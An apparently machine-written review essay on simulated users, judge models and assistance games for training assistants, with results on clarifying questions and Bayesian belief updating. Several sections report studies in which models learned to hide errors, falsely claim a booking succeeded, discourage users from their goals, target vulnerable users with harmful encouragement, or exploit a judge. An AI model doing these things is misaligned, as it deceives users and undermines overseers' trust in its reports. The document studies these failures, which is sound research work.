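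Assistants are trained to be clear, complete and agreeable, which prepares them poorly to play users who are none of these. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous and colleagues therefore trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. The model receives a general summary of what the user wants, writes the user's messages, and can end the conversation.

| Test | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b |
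|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI-text detector | 3% | 80% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1) | 1 | 64 |
| Staying in the user's role when the assistant asks for the answer | 39% | 94% |
| Keeping to its intent when the assistant offers something else | 71% | 95% |

Real users' messages scored 90% on the detector. Starting from a model that had only been pretrained worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant.

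GPT-4o scored 74.6% as an assistant on maths and coding problems when GPT-4o also simulated the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but they didn't test these problems with real users. UserLM-8b gave the assistant only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in the original problem. The assistant can therefore fail because the simulated user explained the task badly. People also explain tasks badly, but the experiment doesn't show how often.

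In the customer service tasks, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on Zhou's index, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent did worse with UserLM-8b than with people, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's trouble following detailed role instructions. A simulator that lowers an assistant's score isn't necessarily more realistic, and one trained on open-ended chats may struggle to play a customer with an order number and a refund to claim.

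*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes another approach, which rewards a simulator when a judge model can't tell its replies from a real user's. In early runs, the simulator learned to exploit the judge, so a judge's flaws can distort the simulator before anyone uses it to train an assistant.

### Do the gains survive with real users?

The user study by Suh and colleagues, in which training with a prompted simulator brought no gain, suggests that they often don't. People preferred the assistant trained with a learned simulator to the one trained with a prompted simulator 57% of the time. The judges' scores, out of 100, show how a developer could miss this:

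| Assistant | Tested with the prompted simulator | Tested with the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the prompted simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the learned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the prompted simulator. Testing an assistant with a simulator it didn't train with reveals much of the problem before anyone pays for a user study.

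Making the simulator larger helped only if it had learned from real users. Increasing the size of such a simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the resulting assistant's win rate over the untrained model from 68% to 75% on WildBench. Larger prompted simulators brought no significant gain, presumably because a more capable assistant model is no better at imitating the vagueness of real users. The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing, role play and editing. It made no significant difference in maths or coding, where success depends less on the conversation.

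A simulated user that is too predictable can cause the same failure. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares an agent trained with a low-temperature simulated user, whose messages are repetitive, to one trained with a higher-temperature user. The agent with the repetitive user earned more reward in training but became less competent as it adapted to that user's quirks.

Simulators do better at comparing finished assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) uses 909 conversations between people and models about maths tutoring and writing documents. Ratings from simulators that had profiles of the users' backgrounds and message styles had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. That is probably enough to tell a good assistant from a bad one, but not to tell apart two similar versions of the same assistant. Comparing assistants also requires less accuracy from a simulator than training does, because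 training steers the assistant towards whatever the simulator gets wrong.

### Real people's reactions to questions

Participants in the CollabLLM study complained about repeated questions and ones they had already answered, which suggests that people object to pointless questions more than to questions in general.

Training with simulated users who are more forthcoming than real people would favour broad questions too much. If an assistant asks a searcher "What are you looking for, and why?", a simulated user may write three useful sentences where a real one types four words. The real user might do better with a choice between two options.

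Judges may miss the annoyance as well. Zhou and colleagues had participants rate the number of questions, the effort of answering them, and other qualities such as whether they would use the agent again. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, and it consistently rated the experience more favorably than people did. Its scores for willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher on a short scale, so an assistant trained on such scores could drive people away without losing reward.

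The participants in these studies came mostly from paid crowd-work sites, so they had a financial reason to keep answering. People who bring their own questions to an assistant aren't paid to continue and can leave at any time.

### What a judge can and can't see

Judge models are reliable for some tasks. In *AutoSim*, the same model that simulated searchers badly also judged whether passages were relevant, and its judgments ranked search systems much as human assessors' did, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. Judging relevance is a narrower task than judging whether a person got what they wanted.

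A mechanical check can also disagree with users. τ-bench gives a reward if the company's database ends up in the right state. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of this disagreement comes from the check, which can't distinguish a botched task from a correct refusal. But customers don't see the database, so some of them may have thought a refund went through when it hadn't.

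Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what preference training does when raters see only part of what happened. The rater has to guess the rest, so training maximises apparent value:

apparent value = Σ P(the rater thinks s happened | what the rater saw) × value of s

In their example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and the rater sees only the log. Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −1, a hidden failure is worth −2 because it takes longer to discover, and no attempt is worth 0. When the log is empty, the rater assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to no attempt, and so values the empty log at −2p. If p is below 0.5, the rater prefers an empty log to a visible error, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

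Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy earns a better rating by making raters overestimate the result more. The opposite fault, overjustification, is putting effort into looking good in a way that makes the result worse. They compare it to a doctoral student who uses the whole weekly meeting to prove how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan. An assistant might likewise ask a needless question because asking looks careful. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, a policy that looks best but isn't truly best must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy.

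Giving the training algorithm information about what raters can't see led to the best behaviour in three of four small tests, though one of those three results was luck. This method can't always work. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so we can't learn from ratings alone how much the user would mind the suppression.

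### Does sharing the user's reward remove the incentive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues write in their introduction that assistance games "remove incentives for deception", but in their conclusion, where a language model supplies the reward, they claim only "less incentive". Only the second claim is defensible for chat assistants, because a judge that reads only the conversation is in the same position as the rater with the log, and knowing the user's intent doesn't help it see that a booking failed.

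Even small changes to the true reward can bring bad incentives back. In one Minecraft experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, to make learning easier. They warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the player from building so it could place the blocks itself.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that an assistant with exactly the right reward can still have reasons to withhold information. It may know something that it can convey only through what it lets the user see. It may hide a fact to find out what the user would choose without it. Or the user may make more mistakes when shown all the details, so showing fewer leads to a better decision. The assistant doesn't need to hide facts to learn the user's preferences if the user can state them, as in a chat.

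Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy becomes less certain but isn't misled. Real users don't know the policy, so they can still be misled.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest experiments on deception, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. The simulated users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

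The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, with remarks like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The researchers had told the filter to look only for harmful behaviour. A judge given the information that the user wanted a ticket and didn't get one would have marked both the lie and the discouragement as failures. This supports the assistance-game approach, provided the judge has access to both the user's intent and the outcome.

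Average scores can also hide harmful behaviour towards a small group of users. In therapy-style conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users give good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change.

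The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show that training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it will. But Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), in whose study preference training taught models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions.

Developers have a practical reason to rely on users' ratings anyway. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* found that assistants trained on the simulated user's own ratings outperformed those trained on a separate judge's scores and needed much less computation. However, the paper measured performance by satisfaction, which would also rise if the assistant told a lie that the user believed.

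### Steering users towards easier goals

An assistant can also get more reward by changing what the user wants. Suppose the booking tool works 40% of the time, and nine in ten users will agree to stay at home if the assistant suggests it. The assistant makes that suggestion first and tries to book only for users who don't agree.

| How the judge scores the outcome | Try to book | Suggest staying at home first |
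|---|---|---|
| By what the user wanted at the start | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| By what the user wants at the end | 0.40 | 0.94 |

In the conversational assistance game, θ is fixed at the start, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to change the user's goals. It can gain from changing them if the game scores it by whichever goals the user currently has. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate the first push at −100, but once converted he rates each further push at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

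Fixing the goal at the start also has a drawback. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant bound to her original goal must refuse, even if she has good reasons for changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which preferences should count. Each either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that the best policy in many situations was to do nothing.

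The choice of simulator affects how much an assistant learns to steer users away from what they asked. GPT-4o, prompted to play the user, dropped its original question in 29% of the tests where the assistant suggested something else, compared with 5% for UserLM-8b. If the reward depends on the user's satisfaction at the end, a simulated user that gives in this easily will teach the assistant to change the subject whenever a task gets hard.

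A judge could treat a new goal differently depending on who suggested it. If the user raised it unprompted, the assistant should follow it. If the assistant raised it, the judge could keep scoring against the old goal. This rule would catch the remark about the weather in New York, but it would also penalise an assistant for mentioning a cheaper flight the next day that the user is glad to take. It also doesn't cover users who had no firm preference until the assistant asked.

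## Do language models already reason this way without being told to?

AssistanceZero and REVOIR keep an explicit belief about what the user wants. An ordinary language model has no separate component for this, but its network might have learned to do something equivalent while being trained to predict text and earn good ratings.

A single request can't show whether a model reasons this way. The table therefore starts with the Santa question and changes the situation a little at a time. At the start, there is a 0.7 probability that the user means the 1947 film, the assistant can't revise its answer, and asking a question would settle what the user means.

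| Change to the situation | Gain from asking | Penalty for asking | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | Ask |
| The user has mentioned that the film is in black and white, which raises the 0.7 to 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Answer |
| This user dislikes questions more | 0.30 | 0.50 | Answer |
| The same user, but a right answer is worth 10 | 3.00 | 0.50 | Ask |
| The same actor played Santa in both films | 0 | 0.10 | Answer |

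A model that asks whenever someone names a film without its year would ask in all five cases and be right in two. In the original case, it would behave the same as a model that plays the assistance game. A useful test therefore has to vary the evidence, the burden of asking, the stakes or the difference an answer would make, and check whether the model's behaviour changes in response.

### Training selects for behaviour

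Rohin Shah likes assistance games as a framework but doubts that they would make advanced AI safe if it comes from scaled-up deep learning. He argues that training is a search for a program that scores well, and that the intelligence is in the program rather than the search. To get the safety benefits of assistance games, the program itself would have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. But training only constrains how the program behaves on the training inputs, and many programs behave the same way on those inputs, only some of which reason about uncertain human wants.

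Even with a perfect reward, a model trained inside an assistance game might learn to infer what its user wants, or it might learn a large collection of habits that happen to earn the same reward.

Shah would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI were going to come from explicit planning or search, because designers could then build in the uncertainty. REVOIR is a small example of such a design. However, a language model still supplies its interpretations and scores, and Shah's doubt applies to that model too.

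The argument shows that training doesn't guarantee this kind of reasoning. It doesn't show that models lack it, which is a matter for experiment.

Shah thinks the framework is useful for analysing how deployed systems should behave, since a person is then present to teach and correct them. He is less sure what it implies for training, where he expects a person to be involved only a small part of the time. Since then, simulated users have stood in for that person during training, but a model can learn to satisfy them by any method that works.

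Three claims about a model are easy to confuse. The first is that it behaves like a player of the assistance game, which tests of its choices can show. The second is that it computes like one, by representing a belief about the user and using that belief to choose. Showing this requires examining the network's internals. The third, which matters most for safety, is that it will keep behaving this way in conditions unlike its training.

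### Why predicting text might teach it

What people write depends on what they want, so a model that can work out a writer's goal will predict the next word better. The best possible prediction has this form:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | goal, text so far) × P(goal | text so far)

Suppose that, given the start of an email to an airline, the writer wants a refund with probability 0.6 and another flight with probability 0.4. If the next word is "money" with probability 0.10 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, the best prediction gives "money" a probability of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.064. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 are P(goal | text so far), which is the same belief that an assistant needs.

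Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models learn to infer writers' goals and beliefs in this way. Researchers have often described in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, as approximate Bayesian inference. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, trace this view to Xie and colleagues (2021) and cite Falck and colleagues (2024), who question it.

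This is a good reason to expect some inference about goals, but the formula describes only the ideal prediction, which a network can approximate without representing any goals. An assistance game also requires the assistant to act on what it infers to help the person. A pure text predictor that inferred that the writer wanted a refund would use this only to predict the rest of the email.

Models handle many indirect requests well. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, wrote 20 scenarios for the doors, keys and gems puzzle that CLIPS also played, 12 of them with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. In one, a person asks for a red key but will also need a yellow one, so a helpful agent would bring both. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as 52 human participants.

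But their prompt contained seven worked examples of the reasoning, while the human participants saw only two walkthroughs. This shows that these models can infer unstated goals when shown how, but not that they do so unprompted.

### Learning from a user's choices

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models update a belief about a user. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then learned which flight the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and each user had fixed preferences about these that the model never saw. Because there were only 624 possible users, the researchers could calculate the ideal belief exactly, using a program they call the Bayesian Assistant.

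The table shows how often each assistant picked the user's favourite from new sets of three flights. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round. Llama 3 70B improved more than people did, but it needed five rounds to get as far as the Bayesian Assistant got in one. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did giving them 30 rounds.

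When 500 people played the users, the same kinds of model did well after a single round and then failed to improve. Most people like cheap flights, so a model can do fairly well by guessing what the average traveller wants. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. A strong initial belief is reasonable, but an assistant that keeps recommending the cheapest flight to someone who has turned it down four times isn't updating that belief.

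These models are old now. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether models trained to reason in words would do better.

### Asking about the right things

The Battleship game in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* tests whether a player asks questions that could change what they do next. One player can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and take up to 40 shots at hidden ships. A partner who sees the whole board answers the questions. The researchers recorded 126 games between people and had three language models play the same boards.

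In these games, 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's could not have revealed anything new, because the player already had enough information to work out the answer. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions. GPT-5 also scored much higher on a measure of shooting accuracy, at 0.72, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama 4 Scout.

The researchers then added explicit calculations to the models. Choosing questions by information gain almost eliminated useless ones but raised the two weaker models' scores by less than 0.03. Their scores rose to 0.78 and 0.76 only when Bayesian calculations also chose the shots and decided when to shoot, so their main weakness was in using the answers. Choosing GPT-5's questions or shots this way did not help it significantly, so in this game it already behaved much like a Bayesian player.

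GPT-5 and the human players asked about 8 questions per game, while the weaker models used nearly all 15. The paper treats asking fewer questions as a sign of skill, but the game has no penalty for asking, so a player who maximised expected reward would have no reason to leave any questions unused while ships remained hidden.

Battleship players know from the rules that they may ask questions. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask when they are unsure what someone means. The model saw three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one of them, such as "Bottom left is bright pink". It had to pick the described grid, or ask for clarification if it was uncertain.

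GPT-5-mini asked in 6% of the easiest rounds and 17% of the others. To see whether it asked when it needed to, Ali and colleagues checked how it did on the same rounds when it couldn't ask. It got 91% of all rounds right, but only 71% of the rounds where it would have asked. This means it would have asked in about two in five of the rounds it got wrong. Asking equally often at random would have included about one in eight of them.

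Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked questions in 24% of rounds, regardless of difficulty, and only 42% of its questions addressed the ambiguity. After a person answered its questions, it got four fewer of those 116 rounds right than before, a difference that could be chance. A smaller Qwen model almost never asked. All three models had instructions to ask when uncertain, so even GPT-5-mini's result is weak evidence of what it would do without those instructions.

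*Beyond expert users* (2026) tests models on shopping, which is closer to what assistants do in practice. It reports that in 20% of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm preferences they had already stated clearly. No model uncovered more than 54% of what the user wanted. The larger models, including GPT-5.2, tended to end the conversation early and look through more products on their own.

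### Costs

A model playing the assistance game should ask fewer questions when the penalty for asking is higher. Berant and colleagues trained a small model with prompts that stated the penalties for questions and words, and gave the same prompts to two larger models without training them. The table shows how often each model asked a question on AmbigQA.

| Penalty per question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Trained Gemma 2 9B |
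|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 34% | 55% |
| 2 | 34% | 30% | 43% |
| 20 | 50% | 22% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked questions twice as often when they carried a high penalty as when they carried none. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often when the penalty was high, though it adjusted less than the much smaller trained model. It also listed several answers in 58% of cases when each word carried a penalty of 5 points out of 100, which offset much of its advantage in accuracy. Berant and colleagues describe the newer model as moderately steerable. The improvement between versions is encouraging, but it comes from a single test.

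*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, in which models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or the expert, but a model that consulted the expert lost up to 1.5 points for the wait, plus a fee in some versions. Because the questions were clear, the test measures how models respond to these penalties, not whether they understand users.

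When the penalty for waiting was highest, asking the expert earned the model at most −0.5 points, even if the expert answered correctly, while answering wrongly without asking earned 0. Asking was therefore a mistake however little the model thought it knew. Seven open models still asked between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time, and six of them asked more often than they did when there was no wait.

The models asked more often on questions where their confidence was lower, which is part of what an assistance game requires. But the expert's accuracy barely affected how often they asked. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased free consultations by at least 42 percentage points, but the largest increase was 5.6 points.

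When the seven models had to work out the better option from the accuracies and the cost, they chose correctly only 58.5–69.0% of the time. Always picking the same option would score 50%. The models did much better when the prompt supplied both expected scores. All seven could tell almost perfectly which of two numbers was larger, so the problem wasn't reading the numbers.

These were small models with their reasoning switched off. In a wider comparison of 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the failure was common but not universal. That comparison had no fee and a stated expert accuracy of 80%. At the highest cost, 28 models clearly asked more than 5% of the time, and 16 asked more than half the time.

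Models for robots show the same rigidity. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested six models that could act or ask a person for help, and none adjusted its rate of asking to the stated cost. One Qwen model asked every time, although the best policy was to stop asking once a question cost more than about 5.3. A Cosmos model asked in 11% of cases when the prompt stated a decision rule and in 89% when it gave only the costs. The Cosmos model always reported a confidence of 100, and a rule that relies on this figure will hardly ever recommend asking.

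### Stakes

Leading models respond much better when the prompt states the stakes and explicitly offers the option to check. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), four models decided whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system, for example in a hospital. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing.

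| Model | Inspected, negligible severity | Inspected, high severity | Inspected at a cost of 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15% | 89% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | nearly always | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 98% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | nearly always | 72% |

The last column comes from a separate set of 50 scenarios, in which all four models always inspected when inspecting was free. All four therefore adjusted their behavior in the right direction for both stakes and cost.

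Tafveez finds that the models responded much less to the probability of a problem. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspections by only 13 to 21 percentage points for the three models that didn't already inspect nearly every time. But the ideal increase isn't very large either. If a problem would cause a failure, inspecting is worth 150 points times the problem's probability, minus the cost of inspecting, which was usually 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. Inspecting is then worthwhile at two of those four costs when the probability is 10% and at all four when it is 70%, an increase of 50 percentage points. But half of the scenarios involved problems of negligible or low severity. If those problems wouldn't cause a failure, inspecting for them gains nothing, and the ideal increase across all scenarios is only about 25 percentage points.

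This result seems to conflict with Ji and colleagues' finding that coding agents barely reacted to signs that a mistake could spread. The difference may be that Tafveez's prompts state the severity and present inspection as one of two choices, while the coding agents had to notice the danger themselves and think of asking. Unlike asking, inspecting a report also doesn't interrupt anyone.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

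Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply and could use some of them to consider whether a question is worth asking, but they apparently didn't in tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions whenever its reasoning effort was set above low, and other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers conclude that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers.

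Extra reasoning brought only small and uneven gains in correctness. These gains weren't enough to match REVOIR or to make questions unnecessary, so asking less wasn't sensible.

Reasoning seems to improve the questions models ask in games where asking is part of the task, as GPT-5's results in Battleship suggest. An ambiguous request doesn't come with the same cue to ask, so the model first has to recognise that asking is worth considering.

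### Looking inside the network

A model's explanation of its choice is poor evidence of how it made that choice. Tafveez found that models appealed to expected value in 92–100% of their reasons for inspecting, even though their inspection rates ranged from 48% to 96%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internals of three versions of Gemma 2 9B from the flight experiment. One had no extra training. Qiu and colleagues had trained another on the users' true choices and a third on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds because the assistant was still unsure. After five rounds, the version trained on the recommendations picked the user's favourite 76% of the time, compared with 61% for the version trained on the true choices.

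The researchers used probes, which are simple models used to estimate a particular quantity from a network's internal activity. They edited that activity to insert a different belief about the user, such as a strong preference for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should have and otherwise stayed the same. An edit with no effect would score 0.50.

| Test | No extra training | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
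|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation | near chance (33%) | 69% | 84% |
| Distance of the decoded belief from the ideal one (lower is better) | no clear belief found | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Recommendation follows an edited belief | – | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Agreement when an exact calculation uses the decoded belief | – | 78% | 86% |

The probes detected no belief about the user in the version without extra training. They could have missed a more complicated encoding, but the model's near-random recommendations also suggest that there was little to find.

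The version trained on true choices fits Shah's argument well. It contained a fairly good belief about the user, but editing that belief hardly changed its recommendations, so it seems to have produced them mostly without using it. The other trained version started from the same network and learned the same task, but it clearly used its belief. The two didn't behave identically, though, so inspecting them wasn't the only way to tell them apart.

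Even the best version's computation was only partly Bayesian. Editing one position in one layer had no effect, and the researchers had to change 33 positions across eight layers to see one. Van Steenkiste and Linzen suggest in their summary that models can internalise the core principles of Bayesian inference. Tsvilodub and colleagues, who include Linzen, conclude more cautiously that the trained model isn't a genuine Bayesian decision-maker.

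The last row of the table fits a wider pattern in which models don't fully use the information they have. Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate a user's preferences from 1 to 5, and recommendations calculated from those ratings were generally better than the models' own. In a study by You and colleagues, using an external rule to decide between a model's answer and an expert's raised scores by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question, with the answers unchanged. The rule worked just as well with the model's average accuracy as with its confidence in each question, so the gain came from doing the comparison properly rather than from a more detailed estimate of what the model knew.

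### Outside the training conditions

Training on flights improved recommendations for other products too. The table shows accuracy after the last round for the three versions of Gemma, none of which was trained on these tasks.

| Task | No extra training | Trained on true choices of flights | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

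The shopping result is more impressive because the products had ordinary written descriptions instead of four numbers. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant also did better with the 500 real people than the Bayesian Assistant itself, whose exact calculation worked poorly when people chose flights that contradicted their stated preferences. But in all of these tasks, a user picks from a short list and the model sees the choice, with no chance to ask a question or do any damage.

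You et al. also trained three models to decide when to consult the expert. On new questions, with costs in the same range as in training, the models lost 59–87% fewer points through bad decisions than before. But they became less consistent. An expert who is right 80% of the time and charges nothing is worth exactly as much as one who is right 90% of the time and charges 0.1 points, yet the trained models treated such pairs differently more often than before. At costs above those in training, SmolLM3-3B made worse decisions than it had before training, while the other two models still improved.

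Even the format of a question can change whether a model acts. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, put the same 48 questions to ten models in five equivalent formats. The share of cases in which a model chose to act shifted by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by as much as 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. The user and the consequences of asking or acting were the same in every format, so a model playing an assistance game would have made the same choices in all five.
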